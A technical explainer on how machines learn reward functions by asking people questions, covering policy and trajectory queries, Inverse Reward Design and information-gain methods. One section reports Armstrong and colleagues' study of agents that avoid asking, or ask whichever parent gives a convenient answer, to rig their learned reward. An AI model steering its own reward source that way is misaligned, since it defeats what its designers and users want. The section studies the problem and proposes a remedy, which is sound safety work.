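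With three answers, the greedy method would add A (or B, which is equally good) to D and C. This list has an EUS of 8, while A, B and C together have 9. The two lists are still equally good as questions. Only candidate 2 leads to the answer "D", and the robot can respond by following B, so both lists have an EPU of 9.

### Avoiding the list of all policies

The greedy method is fast if the options fit in a list. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report these times for 506 options:

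| Method | Time to find a question |
|---|---|
| Maximise EPU exactly | 2 weeks |
| Maximise EUS exactly | 2 days |
| Greedy | 0.93 seconds |
| Repeat the swap until nothing changes | 0.05 seconds |

Repeating the swap is the fastest method, but it can get stuck. If it starts with A and B in the example, it may stay with that pair, whose EPU is 6.

Robots have far more options. With just 10 states and 5 actions, there are almost ten million ways to assign an action to each state. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the search through a list with a mixed-integer program that constructs the next policy directly:

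$$\max_{f,\,y,\,z}\; \sum_r P(r)\,y_r$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_r \le f \cdot r - b_r + M(1 - z_r), \quad y_r \le M z_r, \quad z_r \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The unknown *f* holds the new policy's visitation frequencies, constrained as in Regan and Boutilier's master program. The number *b*ᵣ is the value, under candidate *r*, of the best policy already in the question. The new policy helps under that candidate only if its value, *f* · *r*, is higher than *b*ᵣ, and *y*ᵣ measures the improvement.

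An improvement can't be negative, because the operator can always pick one of the earlier policies. The switch *z*ᵣ accounts for this. When *z*ᵣ is 1, the first constraint limits *y*ᵣ to the difference in value. When *z*ᵣ is 0, the second constraint limits *y*ᵣ to zero, and the very large number *M* stops the first from having any effect.

Once D is in the question, the values of *b*ᵣ for the three candidates are 6, 6 and 0. The program turns on the switch for candidate 3 only and finds the frequencies of policy C. The improvement is 9 with probability 1/3, or 3 on average, which raises the EUS from 4 to 7.

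The program has one yes-or-no variable per candidate, whereas Regan and Boutilier's needed such variables for the adversary's action in every state. It therefore scales better with the size of the environment but worse with the number of candidates. Once these variables are fixed, it is an ordinary linear program, but in the worst case the computer has to consider every combination of their values, or 1,024 combinations for 10 candidates and more than a million for 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximate methods for longer lists.

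### From policies to trajectories

Few people could read two policies covering every state and say which is better. Zhang and colleagues use the policy question as a target and look for a question people can answer that reveals almost the same thing. They call this step *projection*, following Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*. From the set *Q* of answerable questions, the robot picks

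$$\arg\min_{q \in Q}\; H(q^* \mid q),$$

where *q*\* is the policy question and *H* is the uncertainty, in bits, that would remain about its answer after the operator had answered *q*.

In the example, the target question is "D or C?", and its answer depends only on whether candidate 3 is the true one. A trajectory question that separates candidate 3 from the other two leaves no uncertainty about the target. A question that separates candidate 1 instead leaves 0.67 bits on average, because two times out of three the operator's answer to the target could still be either "D" or "C". The projection therefore selects the first question.

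The answerable questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests show *k* short trajectories from the same starting state. The operator picks the one most similar to what they would do. Adding up the rewards along each trajectory could be misleading, because a good route may lead to reward only after the trajectory ends.

To construct the trajectories, the robot groups the candidates by their answer to the policy question, picks one from each group and shows the start of that candidate's optimal behaviour. It doesn't show the compromise policies, such as D, because they may look unlike anything the operator would do. In the example, it might show the starts of A and C. This works only if an operator who wants B finds that A is more similar to B than C is. The robot therefore uses simulated trajectories to compare possible starting states, and chooses one where the answers should reveal the most about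 the target question.

Projection loses the guarantee, since there may be no answerable question close to the target. Cohn found that projection gave nearly the best value of information when the available questions covered a balanced range and included some highly informative ones.

### What the experiments found

Most of the tests used a simulated robot collecting rocks on a 5 × 30 grid. At each step it moved straight or diagonally north, and 5% of the time it moved at random. There were 5 or 10 equally likely candidates, each giving positive rewards for a different group of rocks and −1 for all the others. The positive rewards followed one of three patterns: all were 1, half the candidates had 2 and the rest had 1, or a single candidate had 5 and the rest had 1. Zhang and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of settings, and a program answered the questions.

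With 5 candidates, the greedy policy question was worth nearly as much as the best one and took much less time to find. Picking the best of 10 randomly sampled policy questions always did worse than the greedy method. With 50 samples the gap mostly closed, but the greedy method still did better when only one candidate had the reward of 5, because few random samples included a policy that collected those rocks.

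Projection, which chooses trajectory questions, had two main competitors, both from earlier work by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. One picks the question expected to change the belief most, and the other picks the trajectories that differ most. With two answers per question, projection beat both for 5 and for 10 candidates, and its lead grew when some candidates had larger rewards at stake. With more answers, the lead shrank because almost any varied set of trajectories separated the important candidates. With 8 answers and 10 candidates, all the trajectory questions were worth much less than the greedy policy question, because it was hard to find eight equally revealing trajectories from one starting point. Projection took the longest to compute, by a few seconds.

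In a driving simulation, the five candidate reward functions included those of drivers who avoid other cars, drivers who try to hit them, and careful drivers who prefer the left or right lane. With two answers, projection did as well as the policy question it approximated. A good question compares a trajectory that hits the car ahead with one that goes round it. The rule that looks for the greatest difference instead compares the far-left trajectory with the far-right one, so the answer doesn't show whether the operator wants a collision.

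These results depend on simulated operators who never made mistakes and on a robot with an exact model of how they chose. They also come from cases where the robot could ask very few questions. As the number of yes-or-no questions approaches log₂ of the number of candidates, a good strategy is to rule out half the candidates with each question, and Zhang and colleagues found that the belief-change rule came close to doing this.

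The theory also changes when there is more than one question. Cohn and colleagues give an example with four policies that a person might rank in any order. Two choices between single policies can rule out only two of the four. Asking which of two pairs contains the best policy, and then comparing the two policies in that pair, always finds the best one. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to choose between sets unless the sets match familiar categories.

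### When asking changes the score

An answer can never hurt if it only reveals a person's already fixed reward function. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents for which the answer itself sets the reward they try to maximise. Such an agent may avoid a question, or ask whoever will give the most convenient answer.

In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer settles the matter. Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a small grid world. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks, its score is the average of the two reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues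 treated the mother's answer as the correct one and trained agents on several versions of the problem:

| What the parents would say | What the agent learns to do | Its own score | Its true reward | True reward with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
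| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent can predict this, but asking would limit its score to less than 1. If it doesn't ask, the money is still worth 5, half of its full value of 10. When the parents disagree, the agent chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. It walks to the mother and back so that the banker's reward function applies, although going straight to the money would be better under either reward function.

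A robot that follows Bayes' rule has no reason to do either of these things. Its belief before a question must equal the average of its possible beliefs afterwards. If it is certain that both parents will say "doctor", and it takes their word as evidence of the right career, it must already believe that "doctor" is right. It therefore gains nothing by avoiding them. Zhang and colleagues' robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The incentive would return if a robot could predict that a certain wording would push people towards an answer but still treated that answer as the truth.

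Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it learns on average. Preventing rigging isn't enough. In the third row of the table, both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the agent can't shift the average, but it still asks the father because he is closer. A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts outside the agent's control determine the reward and answers are only evidence of those facts.

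Their remedy is to define the reward by what the person would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid world, the correct career is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. The agent doesn't need to ask her if it already knows her answer, and it can't substitute the father's answer if it doesn't. The same remedy works for an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That agent could write the note itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if the instruction referred to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on.

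The remedy requires designers to decide in advance what the default policy is, what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The agent also has to estimate an answer that it may never hear. Finally, the remedy conflicts with letting people correct the learning process while the agent is running, since Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify this way to be riggable.

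## Choices between reward functions: Active Inverse Reward Design

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot asks its operator to choose between policies. Designers usually work with reward functions instead. They write one, watch what the system does, and revise the function until the system behaves well. Active Inverse Reward Design (AIRD) turns this trial and error into a series of questions. The machine offers the designer a few reward functions and asks which one works best in a training environment. The designer can answer by comparing the behaviour each function produces, and none of the functions has to be correct.

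### A written reward function as evidence

AIRD extends a method for interpreting a single, already written reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a machine should treat such a function, which they call a *proxy*, as evidence about what the designer wants, because the designer has only checked it in a few settings. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training environment has no lava, so the proxy has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the proxy literally will later drive through lava.

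Inverse Reward Design (IRD) assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, by the standard of the true reward function. For a candidate with weights *w*, the probability that the designer writes the proxy *w̃* is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tilde w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta\, w\cdot\phi(w')}}.$$

Here φ(*w̃*) lists the feature totals the robot would expect in the training environment if it followed the proxy, such as the number of grass squares it would cross. Multiplying them by *w* gives the candidate's score for that behaviour. This is the Boltzmann model again, but the options are now reward functions, each scored by the behaviour it produces.

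No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava total is zero for every proxy and the lava weight has no effect on the formula. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, whatever the proxy's lava weight is.

The formula takes a lot of computation because the sum in the denominator covers every proxy the designer might have written, and the computer has to plan with each one to find out what behaviour it produces. The sum also differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel in Bayes' rule. It measures how good the alternatives were under each candidate. If nearly every proxy would have led to good behaviour under some candidate, the designer's choice is weak evidence for that candidate.

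Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The other sums over trajectories instead, which amounts to running inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour.

Their robot drew a sample of reward functions from the resulting belief and chose the route whose worst score in the sample was highest. On test maps where lava covered 5% of the squares, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the proxy literally. But the same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to using the belief well.

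### What a choice from a short list adds

Asking the designer for another reward function wouldn't help much, because it would again show only which behaviour is best in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues realised that the machine could learn more by restricting the designer's choice. If the options exclude the designer's favourite behaviour, the answer shows which of two inferior behaviours the designer prefers.

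Suppose Alice's flight-shopping program trains on three tickets. For Alice, each dollar counts as −1, a layover as −5 and an overnight flight as −3.

| Ticket | Layover | Overnight | Value to Alice | Value without an overnight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | −14 | −11 |
| $7 | No | Yes | −10 | −7 |
| $8 | Yes | No | −13 | −13 |

Alice's proxy, which has no overnight penalty, correctly buys the $7 ticket. Suppose her true reward function and the same function without the overnight penalty are equally likely candidates. The $7 ticket is best under both, so she is likely to write a proxy that buys it in either case. If a third of all possible proxies buy each ticket and β = 1, the probability that she does so is 0.94 with the overnight penalty and 0.98 without it. The program's belief that Alice minds overnight flights therefore falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

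With AIRD, the program instead asks Alice to choose between two reward functions. The first subtracts only a point per dollar, so a program optimizing it would buy the $6 ticket. The second subtracts only a point for an overnight flight, so a program optimizing it would buy the $8 ticket. Alice would never write either function, but the $8 ticket is better for her by one point, so she picks the second with probability 0.73. If she didn't mind overnight flights, the $8 ticket would be worse by two points and the probability would be 0.12. When she picks the second function, the program's belief in the overnight penalty rises from 0.50 to 0.86.

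Alice's answer shifts the program's belief enough to change which ticket it buys. Suppose it must next choose between a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one, both nonstop. Under its initial belief, the average overnight penalty is 1.5 points, less than the $2 price difference, so the program would buy the overnight ticket. After Alice's answer, the average penalty is 2.6 points, so the program correctly buys the daytime ticket.

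The question works because layovers don't affect either reward function. If both subtracted 5 points for a layover, the $7 ticket would score highest under both, and Alice's answer wouldn't help tell them apart.

If the designer never makes mistakes, a free choice among *N* reward functions has at most *N* possible outcomes. Enough pairwise comparisons can reveal the designer's whole ranking, which is one of up to *N*! possible orders. With the three tickets, comparisons can reveal which of six possible orders is Alice's, rather than only her favourite.

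A short list also makes the response model easier to compute and more realistic. The denominator covers only the reward functions in the question, and the machine has the exact list. IRD requires an assumption about which proxies the designer considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined what happens when a machine is wrong about the options a person had. The error usually does harm, though some kinds are much worse than others. In the extreme case, the machine infers that the person picked the worst option for the true reward function, and it learns the opposite of what they want.

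### Choosing which reward functions to show

AIRD has two types of question. The simpler type, a *discrete query*, is a list of reward functions like the one Alice saw. AIRD ranks these lists by their information gain over the candidates for the true reward function.

Checking every list would take too long, since 100 reward functions can form about 75 million lists of five. AIRD builds a list greedily, as Zhang and colleagues do, but it starts with a random reward function and scores each addition by information gain. This takes roughly 400 calculations.

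The 100 reward functions are a random *pool* drawn from a much larger set. Leaving out the rest does little harm because so many reward functions have the same optimal policy that a small pool can still produce most of the possible behaviours. This ambiguity hampers inverse reinforcement learning, but it helps here because a question only needs reward functions that produce different behaviour. For Alice's three tickets, three reward functions would be enough.

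The same shortcut wouldn't work for the candidates for the true reward function. Two candidates that rank the same ticket highest today may rank different tickets highest tomorrow, so AIRD keeps a probability distribution over the full set. The reward functions in the question can even have a different form from the candidates.

Before the first question, the computer plans with each reward function in the pool and stores samples of the resulting trajectories. To predict Alice's answer under a candidate, it applies that candidate's weights to the stored feature totals and puts the results into the Boltzmann formula. It uses the same numbers to update its belief after she answers. Adding a candidate requires some arithmetic but no planning, because the computer only has to score the stored trajectories with it.

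### Letting the designer set a few weights

Two reward functions chosen for their information gain may differ in many ways, and Alice may struggle to say which of two very different bad itineraries is worse. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second type of query, the *feature query*, in which the machine fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest. They imagine an interface with sliders, where Alice moves a weight and sees how the program's behaviour changes.

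What the program learns from Alice's answer depends on the fixed weights as well as the free ones. Suppose the program fixes the price weight at −1 and the layover weight at 0, and asks Alice to set the overnight penalty. The program buys the $6 ticket if the penalty is below 2 and the $8 ticket if it is above 2. Alice prefers the $8 ticket, so she moves the slider past 2. If the program had fixed the layover weight at −5, its true value, it would have bought the $7 ticket for every overnight penalty below 6. Alice would have been equally happy with a penalty of 0 or 3, so her answer wouldn't have helped the program choose between them.

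AIRD picks the free weights greedily, one at a time. To score a question, it reduces each slider to nine positions if there is one free weight, five if there are two, or three if there are three. It then uses gradient descent to look for fixed weights that raise the information gain, repeatedly making small changes in the most promising direction.

This needs a planner whose behaviour changes smoothly with the weights. An exact planner switches abruptly between tickets, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect. AIRD uses *soft value iteration*, which produces slightly random policies that favour better actions, so the probability of buying each ticket changes gradually. The search can still get stuck at a mediocre question, but starting it from the best of several random settings improved the results considerably. The computer has to plan while it searches because the fixed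 weights can take any value.

### What the experiments found

Mindermann and colleagues tested AIRD in two settings. In the first, a program chose among 100 flights, each with 20 randomly generated features. In the second, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with walls and 20 objects. It had to get close to "hot" objects and stay away from "cold" ones, and its features were its distances from each object.

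In both settings, the machine asked 20 questions about one training environment. After each answer, it planned for 100 new environments, with different flights or objects in different places, using the average reward function under its current belief. The main measure was its regret in these new environments.

The machine usually started with a million equally likely candidates, or about 20 bits of uncertainty. A choice among five reward functions provides at most 2.3 bits, so even perfect answers couldn't reliably identify the true one in fewer than nine questions. A program generated the answers from the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5, so they were imperfect. The machine interpreted them using the same model and β, an advantage it wouldn't have with a real designer.

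The first experiment compared random questions offering 2, 10 or 50 reward functions with full IRD, which offered all 10,000. This test used only 10,000 candidates to keep the exact IRD calculation feasible. Longer lists gave better results on the first question because they revealed more about the best behaviour in the training environment. But after as few as five questions, short lists led to lower regret in new environments than full IRD did. By then the earlier answers had mostly established the best training behaviour, so repeating the full list could add little.

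With five reward functions per question and a pool of 100, choosing questions greedily led to much lower regret than choosing them at random or using full IRD. The advantage over random questions grew over time, probably because a random question is unlikely to concern the few things that are still uncertain. Greedy selection did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions, with far less computation.

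For questions with one free weight, carefully choosing both the free weight and the fixed ones gave the best results. Choosing only the free weight and setting the others to zero still gave good results and saved computing time.

Mindermann and colleagues also added up the regret after each of the 20 questions, so faster learning gives a better score. On this measure, longer lists of selected reward functions did substantially better than shorter ones, and questions with a single free weight also did well. But the simulated designer judged long lists as accurately as short ones, which people probably can't do. Since long lists are most useful at the start and short ones later, they suggest shortening the list as the questioning proceeds.

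### Simple questions about a complicated reward

The reward functions in the questions were all weighted sums of features, but the true reward function doesn't have to be. Alice might hate a layover at night far more than the separate penalties for layovers and overnight flights suggest. Representing this requires an extra term that applies only when a ticket has both. Alice can still answer questions without this term, because she chooses between two simple reward functions by looking at the tickets an agent would buy using each one. Her choice is evidence about any candidate that assigns values to those tickets.

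Mindermann and colleagues tested this with quadratic rewards, which contained hundreds of such interaction terms. Questions about simple weighted sums were enough to learn these rewards, and selected feature queries again had lower regret than random ones or full IRD. In practice, a designer could answer questions about a few understandable features while the machine learned a reward function over much more detailed ones.

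Active Inverse Reward Design works only if the candidates include complicated reward functions. When the machine wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident in a wrong answer, with low entropy but high regret in new environments.

In the flight example, Alice rejects the $6 ticket because it involves a night in an airport. A program that considers only weighted sums has to attribute her choice to the overnight penalty, so it will later pay too much to avoid nonstop overnight flights. More answers of this kind make the program more certain, because they rule out the other weighted sums. Entropy measures only how well the program has narrowed down the candidates on its list. It can be low even when the true reward function was never on the list, so low entropy isn't a safe reason to stop asking.

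### Rewards or trajectories

Since Alice judges reward functions by their behaviour, the machine could show her two trajectories and ask which is better. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published such a method in 2017. Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons for asking her to choose between reward functions instead.

One advantage of asking about reward functions instead of trajectories is that good questions are easier to find. An agent that makes 20 moves in four possible directions has about a trillion possible sequences of moves, most of them pointless. Reward functions with 20 weights form a smaller and more orderly space, and engineers have often chosen the features carefully. Each reward function also produces purposeful behaviour, which should be easier to judge than a random trajectory.

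These are good reasons to use reward functions to generate the options, but it doesn't follow that the designer needs to see them. In a discrete query, AIRD's response model depends only on the behaviour, so showing Alice the tickets without the formulas would provide the same information. Generating options this way also limits a question to behaviour that some reward function in the pool would produce. Mindermann and colleagues didn't compare AIRD with a trajectory method, and they list the claim that AIRD needs fewer questions as still to be tested.

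The case for feature queries is stronger because a slider covers a whole range of reward functions. Alice can search through hundreds of them without looking at each one, which she could not do with a list of trajectories.

Mindermann and colleagues add that Alice could set an understandable weight directly, without looking at trajectories. But the response model assumes that she chooses the weight for its effect in the training environment. Suppose the program fixes the price weight at −3 per dollar and the layover weight at 0. Alice knows that an overnight flight is worth −3 to her and enters that number. With these weights the program buys the $6 ticket, so it wrongly concludes that she prefers it to the $8 one. To get the $8 ticket, she would have had to enter a penalty above 6.

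Even specialists find it hard to judge reward functions from their formulas. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between two reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. Participants were to pick the one that better matched the wishes of an expert who had ranked 12 trajectories. They could all consult this ranking and watch videos of the trajectories.

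When participants saw only the two formulas, they picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. In another condition, they also saw a score for how well each reward function's ranking of the trajectories agreed with the expert's. Their success rate rose to 93%, or 95% with a chart of the two rankings.

The score is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked the opposite way, divided by the number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Four driving outcomes make six pairs. A reward function that gets one pair wrong, by ranking a 10% risk of a crash above staying parked, scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Computing the score requires no policy training, but it does require someone to rank the trajectories first, so the participants' success depended on comparisons the expert had already made.

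### Answers from real designers

Mindermann and colleagues used no human participants, and they wanted to find out whether people really are more accurate with short lists. Muslimani and colleagues asked participants something close to a two-option AIRD question, but they chose the pairs in advance, and the participants were interpreting someone else's wishes.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the sliders and the inference, but not the selection of questions. Participants adjusted reward weights to make a simulated robot follow a given route. They either looked for one set of weights that worked in every training environment or set the weights separately for each environment. In the second case, the computer treated each set as evidence about a single true reward function and combined the sets with IRD's formula.

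Thirty people did this for a grid world and 60 for a robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Averaged over the two studies, working on one environment at a time took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret in new environments, and participants found it much easier. In the grid world, IRD's formula also improved the reward functions people designed for all the environments together, but these still had higher regret than the ones designed separately.

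The benefit was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, people had to balance them all at once under either approach, and the two performed about equally well. This supports the idea behind feature queries, that people do better with a few trade-offs at a time. But Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route, so they didn't have to work out their own preferences. Real designers have to do this, and their mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann model.

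### Larger problems

Planning in advance is easy for 100 flights or a small grid. But for a robot that learns from camera images, a pool of 100 reward functions could require 100 training runs before the first question.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, removed a similar bottleneck. Earlier methods for computing a belief about the reward function from demonstrations had to solve a complete planning problem for every reward function they sampled. Brown and Niekum's method summarises each ranked demonstration as a list of feature totals, so testing a new reward function takes only a multiplication, as with AIRD's stored trajectories. On tasks with visual input, it produced policies competitive with those of a leading method that learned only a single best guess. However, it relies on preferences between existing demonstrations and doesn't construct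 new questions.

Other researchers still do the training runs, but use language models to propose better reward functions. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains an agent on each. A person ranks videos of the agents, and the language model receives the best and worst reward functions as examples for its next attempt.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applies a similar loop to a racing game. To limit the number of training runs, the system first scores the proposed reward functions for alignment and discards the weaker ones. A model that can interpret video then compares the trained agents in pairs, and a person comments only on the winner. Both systems keep AIRD's idea of judging a reward function by the behaviour it produces. But they look for one good reward function, whereas AIRD chooses its options to reveal as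 much as possible about which candidate is true.

### Features missing from the training environment

AIRD can't learn about lava in a training environment that has none. Every behaviour it can show the designer there has a lava total of zero, so no answer can affect its belief about the lava weight.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended AIRD to groups of environments. The machine selects one question, a list of five reward functions, for the whole group. The designer answers it separately in each environment, because the reward function that works best in one may not work best in another. The updated belief then carries over to the next group. Simulated answers on a 12 by 12 grid gave these results:

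| Environments | Questions needed | Separate answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | About 50 to get close; never found the exact reward function | About 50 |
| Groups of 5, up to 5 questions per group | 6 | 30 |
| Groups of 5, 1 question per group | 3 | 15 |
| Groups of 10, up to 3 questions per group | 1 | 10 |

The number of answers is a fairer measure of human effort than the number of questions, because the single question in the last row still requires the designer to compare five behaviours in each of ten environments, or 50 in total. Liampas also tried asking for one overall answer per group, but the belief then failed to settle on a reward function. All the tests selected questions with a method that needs little computation, so they don't show how much variety would add to AIRD's better selection methods.

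In another test, each new group of environments introduced features absent from earlier ones. The machine needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance. Until then, it could use a cautious planner that subtracted the variance of the possible rewards from their average. While the machine was very uncertain, this planner roughly halved the variance of the reward it could expect, but often chose overly safe routes with much lower rewards. A stronger penalty for uncertainty can make an agent ignore its goal and stay where it is.

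The features in Liampas's test were new to the environments, but the reward function already had a weight for each of them. Sometimes the designer has to add a feature that nobody had listed. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) reuses all the earlier answers when this happens. Its program calculates the value of the new feature along the trajectories that the earlier reward functions produced, then recomputes the belief with the extra weight included. An old answer can therefore give evidence about a feature the designer hadn't yet thought of, as long as the feature varied in those environments.

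He and Dragan's program also looks for environments where the designer's answer should be most informative. In a test with 14 robotics experts, who designed reward functions for a simulated car, choosing environments this way led to fewer driving violations in new traffic scenes than choosing them at random or by difficulty. The program has to solve a planning problem for every pair of sampled reward function and possible environment. The researchers could solve these problems simultaneously because their car had simple, known dynamics. They consider it an open question how to do this efficiently when each solution requires reinforcement learning.

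## Choices between trajectories: volume removal and information gain

Alice compares reward functions by the tickets they lead to, so the computer has to plan with every reward function it might show her. Robotics researchers usually skip this planning and construct two trajectories directly, such as two ways of driving past another car. The person watches both and picks the better one. The computer needs a simulator to predict where a sequence of actions leads, but it doesn't need to find the best policy for any candidate reward function.

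### How an answer cuts the space of weights

The reward is again a weighted sum of features. If Φ(A) lists the feature totals of trajectory A, its reward is *w* · Φ(A), and a person with weights *w* prefers A to B when

$$w \cdot \psi > 0, \qquad \psi = \Phi(A) - \Phi(B).$$

The weights that make the two trajectories equally good satisfy *w* · ψ = 0. They form a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. The vector ψ is perpendicular to this line or plane and points toward the weights that make A better.

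In the coffee room, the detour takes two more moves than the straight route and crosses three fewer rug squares. So ψ is (2, −3), and the owner prefers the detour if the penalty for a rug square is more than two-thirds of the penalty for a move. The cut always passes through the origin, because doubling every weight leaves the preference unchanged. An error-free comparison can therefore reveal only the ratios between weights, so researchers usually confine the weights to a ball of radius 1.

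Each further answer makes another cut, and the true weights lie in the piece that remains. Under the Boltzmann model, the weights on the rejected side become less probable but are not ruled out, and those far from the plane lose the most probability.

### Searching for the best cut

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied this to driving. Each question fixes the starting positions and the other car's movements, then shows two possible sequences of steering and acceleration for the person's own car. There are infinitely many such pairs, and the computer searches for the one that maximises

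$$\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \mid w)],\;\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \mid w)]\,\big\}.$$

If the person answers "A", each candidate keeps a fraction *P*(A | *w*) of its probability and loses the rest, before the machine rescales the belief. The total loss is the *volume removed*. The question's score is the smaller of the losses from the two possible answers. It is highest when both answers are equally likely under the current belief, so that either one removes half of the total probability.

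To estimate the score, the computer samples weight vectors from its belief and averages over them. This average changes smoothly with the steering and acceleration, so the computer can improve a pair of trajectories by small adjustments. It picks each question without considering later ones, but with perfect sampling and search, it would need only about three times as many questions to remove 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy.

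Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated driver with five features: staying on the road, keeping to a lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. They measured the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true weights. This starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the sampled weights are right. After 200 questions, the belief had settled close to the true weights. The method learned significantly faster than one that picked the best pair from a fixed random set. It also beat a method that sampled two reward functions from the belief and showed the best driving for each in a random traffic scene.

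Constructing the pair helped because informative trajectories are hard to find. When queries could use any combination of feature differences, even one no car could produce, choosing from a fixed set worked just as well as constructing the pair.

In a study with real people, each participant answered 10 questions, and the belief started from a set of reference weights. Participants preferred driving based on the learned weights to driving based on altered weights. But the learned weights were very similar for most participants, so the study didn't show that the method could capture individual tastes. The researchers attributed this similarity to the limited features and simulator.

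### When identical trajectories score best

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal gives its highest possible score to a useless question, one whose options are identical. Every candidate reward function then predicts each answer with probability 1/2, so either answer halves every candidate's probability. This counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 doubles them all and restores the original belief.

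They used a slightly different score, the average volume removed instead of the minimum, but it is also highest for an even split. The question about the detour and the straight route scores 0.49, and a choice between two mirror-image routes scores 0.50. Their information gains are 0.30 bits and zero, respectively.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to a weak search, which tends to stop at a more useful pair before it finds one with identical trajectories. The tutorial *Learning Objectives and Preferences* gives a simplified update in which candidates that agree with the answer keep all their probability. An identical pair then removes nothing and scores zero, so the proof applies only to volume removal with the full Boltzmann model, the version Bıyık and colleagues tested.

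Pairs that are almost identical are a more practical problem. Suppose a car is learning how fast a person wants it to merge, and it assigns equal probability to every speed from 20 to 30 mph. Dividing that range in half means asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, and hardly anyone could tell the difference.

### Why information gain favours easy questions

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, estimated from a sample of weight vectors by the formula that Merker and colleagues later adopted. The formula takes the logarithm of a ratio, which compares how probable an answer is under one candidate with how probable it is on average. If every candidate gives the same prediction, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the score. For the rug question, with one sample for each candidate, the calculation is:

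| Answer | Candidate | Probability | Ratio to average | Probability × log₂ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | Rug squares cost a point each | 0.88 | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| Detour | The rug is free | 0.27 | 0.47 | −0.29 |
| Straight | Rug squares cost a point each | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Straight | The rug is free | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.57 |

The last column adds up to 0.60, and dividing by the number of samples, two, gives the same 0.30 bits as before. The calculation uses the same probabilities as volume removal and takes about as long.

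When written as a difference of two entropies, the score favors easy questions because the entropy it subtracts measures how close the person's choice is to random. A question scores well if the machine can't predict the answer but the person, whatever their weights, would be fairly sure of it.

Suppose A is better than B by some gap under one candidate and worse by the same gap under another, with β = 1. The machine expects either answer equally often, however large the gap is:

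| Gap in reward | Machine's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.5 |

Volume removal can't distinguish these questions, while information gain strongly favours the last. Nobody had to add a separate term for ease.

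"Easy" here means only that the options differ a lot in reward. Two trajectories can differ in six features at once and be tiring to compare even though one is much better. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and one version of the penalty is lower for pairs that differ mainly in a single feature. The robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Stopping then is optimal because information has diminishing returns, so no later question can be expected to provide more than the best one available now. This method requires someone to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. Perrault and Boutilier's thermostat avoids that decision by measuring both the benefit and the burden of a question in money.

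People can also answer "about equal". The model then has a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person notices. With δ = 1, someone who sees two identical trajectories says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. In three of four simulated tasks, the robot learned faster when it used the "about equal" answers than when it discarded them.

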